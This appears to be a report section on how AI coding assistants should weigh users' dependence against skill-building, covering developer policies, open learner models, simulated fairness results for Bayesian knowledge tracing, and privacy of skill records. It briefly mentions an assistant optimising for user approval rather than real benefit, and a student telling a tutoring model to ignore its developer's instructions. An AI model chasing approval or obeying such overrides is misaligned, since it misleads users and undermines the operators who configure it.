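If a user says she wants to learn a skill but keeps asking for the code, it isn't obvious which choice the assistant should respect. In *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) separate a user's immediate approval of an action from her later judgement of whether it helped. An assistant that optimises for approval can become more popular without becoming more helpful. But the assistant has to act before the user makes that later judgement, so refusing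 her the code for the sake of that judgement would mean guessing what it will be. It seems better to give her the code and ask a few weeks later whether she still wants to learn the skill.

### Developers' rules on dependence

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. They say the situation is different if the person has expressed a wish to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. They also say Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

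In this report's terms, w is close to zero until the user says otherwise. The exception for inferred harm is harder to apply. To conclude that the programmer's reliance is bad for her, the assistant would need some idea of how the reliance affects her skill, and it can learn little about that from a single conversation.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be open about any way it is not helping fully, instead of passing off a weaker reply as its best. A hint meets this standard if the assistant makes clear that it is holding back the full fix. Separately, they compare dependence on AI for information to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. They consider it healthy as long as people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. A programmer who can no longer read concurrent code has lost one way to notice when the assistant's fixes get worse.

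OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a model to push back politely on a request that seems to be against the user's interests, but says it should respect the user's final decision. The model may consider the user's long-term goals, but it may not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor imply. It therefore seems free to offer the programmer a hint, but not to insist on one. Another passage favours helping users build tools over making decisions for them, but its example is whether to end a relationship, which has little to do with skill at work. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that dealt mainly with other matters, such as teenagers' interactions with the assistant and replies to false premises. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

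When a business and its users want different things, both companies' rules mostly favour the business. OpenAI's rules rank the instructions of a product's developer above those of its users. In one example, a tutoring product tells the model to give a ninth-grade algebra student hints but no solutions. If the student tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep guiding the student. By the same ranking, an employer's instruction to supply finished code would override an employee's request for hints.

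Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should also lean towards following the business's instructions, except those that would actively harm users or deceive them in ways that damage their interests. A business may limit Claude's help but may not make Claude work against its users. A ban on teaching during working hours therefore looks permissible. But Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so the programmer would at least know to look for lessons elsewhere.

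### Showing users the estimate

Users can object to an estimate of their skill only if they can see it. Designers of tutoring systems call a learner model an *open learner model* if the learner can inspect it. Some open learner models also let the learner question or correct them.

*Intelligent Tutors for Adult Learners* (Gupta, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) describes a college algebra tutor for adults who had returned to education. It estimates mastery of each skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing and shows the estimates as progress bars. Students can let the system pick problems on skills they haven't mastered, or choose a type of problem themselves. Use was voluntary and earned no course credit. Of 3,510 students with access, 520 opened the tutor, 158 completed at least one problem and 81 solved five or more. In the first term, when the tutor was in four classes and the researchers could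 support each teacher, about 62 percent of students opened it. In the last term, when it was in 58 classes, 14 percent opened it.

Everyone who used the tutor could see the bars, so the deployment can't show whether the bars improved learning or helped students judge their own skill better. Talebirad and colleagues cite a review of 138 randomised studies with more encouraging results. Prompting people to monitor their progress towards a goal helped them reach it, especially when they recorded or reported that progress. Those studies covered goals in general, and the benefit presumably depends on having a goal. A programmer who has chosen to learn concurrency might find a progress bar useful, while one who only wants working code would probably ignore it.

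Showing users the skill estimate can also make it less accurate, as may have happened with the on-screen skill meter in Corbett and colleagues' Lisp tutor. An assistant that displays its estimates should therefore still rely on checks that users complete without help and that seeing the estimate doesn't make easier to pass.

If the user disputes an estimate, the assistant can treat what she says as evidence. Suppose the estimate is 35 percent and she says that she can repair lost updates alone. If 80 percent of people with the skill would say so, and 30 percent of people without it, her statement raises the estimate to 59 percent. The assistant can then give her one unaided check. If people without the skill have a 10 percent chance of passing by guessing, and people with it have a 10 percent chance of failing by a slip, the estimate moves to 93 percent if she passes and 14 percent if she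 fails. People often misjudge their skill, so the assistant shouldn't just replace the estimate with her own, even though that would be easier. Her choice of help should take effect immediately, whatever the estimate.

The assistant should show the user the evidence for its skill estimate as well as the number. She can't easily tell whether an estimate of 35 percent is wrong, but she can see that the record includes a bug that a colleague fixed on her computer.

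### Errors in both directions

If the estimate is too low, an expert gets hints she doesn't need. If the hints take fifteen minutes a week, they waste 13 hours a year, but she will notice the error and can override it. If the estimate is too high, an assistant that avoids slowing down skilled people will give finished fixes to someone who is trying to learn, and she may not notice until she has to work alone. An open learner model is probably most useful against this second error, since it shows her that the assistant has marked a skill as mastered when she knows she lacks it.

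Such errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, simulated 400 students, half of them slow learners with a 5 percent chance of acquiring a skill at each exercise, and half fast learners with a 30 percent chance. A tutor taught them 20 skills and moved on from each when its estimate reached 0.95. The results depended on whose learning rate the tutor's model assumed:

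| Model used by the tutor | Slow learners: skills learned | Slow learners: exercises | Fast learners: skills learned | Fast learners: exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow learning | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Assumes fast learning | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Fitted to both groups together | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Estimates each student's rate | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

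When the model assumed fast learning, the tutor moved slow learners on before they had learned a third of the skills. When it assumed slow learning, fast learners did about 50 percent more exercises than they needed. A model fitted to all learners still gave fast learners about 40 percent more than they needed.

The model in the last row starts with equal odds that a student is slow or fast and updates them after each answer. No student knows a skill at the start, so the first answer gives no information about their speed. A slow learner has a 23 percent chance of getting the second exercise right and a fast learner 38 percent, because the fast learner is more likely to have learned from the first. A right answer therefore raises the probability that the student is fast from 50 to 62 percent. The model carries this estimate over to later skills and so improves as the student works through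 them. It also did fairly well with students whose learning rate was between the model's two rates. They learned 94 percent of the skills in 168 exercises, compared with 98 percent in 184 exercises under a model that had their true rate.

A model can predict two groups' answers equally well and still lead to unequal teaching. Tschiatschek and colleagues showed this with a different pair of simulated groups, using a model with an AUC of 0.67 for each. A tutor using that model taught one group 29 percent of the skills and the other 75 percent. When the tutor used the correct model for each group, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.67, but both groups learned 96 percent of the skills. A developer who judged fairness only by whether the AUCs were equal would have chosen the first tutor.

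These students followed the Bayesian model exactly and never forgot anything, so the percentages don't apply to real people. The groups differed only in how they learned and answered, but similar errors could also occur between groups that differ in age, sex or language. For example, an estimator that relies partly on how people write to estimate expertise might underrate a skilled programmer working in her second language.

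### Who else can see the record

A log of someone's declining skills could affect her pay, her promotion or whether she keeps her job. Using the log this way may also be unfair, because an employer that insisted on finished fixes would have helped cause the decline.

An estimate of a user's skill can be accurate enough for choosing a hint but far too inaccurate for judging the person. Suppose an employer has 200 programmers who could once repair lost updates, and 10 of them no longer have the skill. Each takes one unaided check, and 90 percent of those without the skill fail it, as do 10 percent of those who still have it. Of the 28 people who fail, 19 still have the skill. Those 19 get a hint they don't need if the assistant acts on the result, but some of them could lose their jobs if a manager does.

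If the programmer knows that a manager can read the record, she also has more reason to avoid checks or get outside help with them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the first example it lists is performance at work. An estimate of a named employee's skill would very probably count as profiling. The regulation also gives people a right to see the data that an organisation holds about them and to demand that it correct mistakes. Anthropic's rules forbid Claude to take part in clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations, even if a business instructs it to. This prohibition does not cover monitoring that the law allows an employer to do.

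Talebirad and colleagues propose that the user should control what a personal AI observes, and be able to correct, narrow or revoke its access. Keeping the data on the user's own device would make this easier. They warn that a platform with other goals could use the same information to target advertising. Their prototype has had only one user, over six months, so it is weak evidence of how most people would use such controls.

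An employer may still have a good reason to know whether anyone on a team could cope without the assistant. The assistant could withhold names and report only that at least three people can repair a lost update alone, though in a team of four this would reveal a lot about each person. A user who wants no record could instead have the assistant follow a simple rule, such as offering a hint before the answer for skills she chooses.
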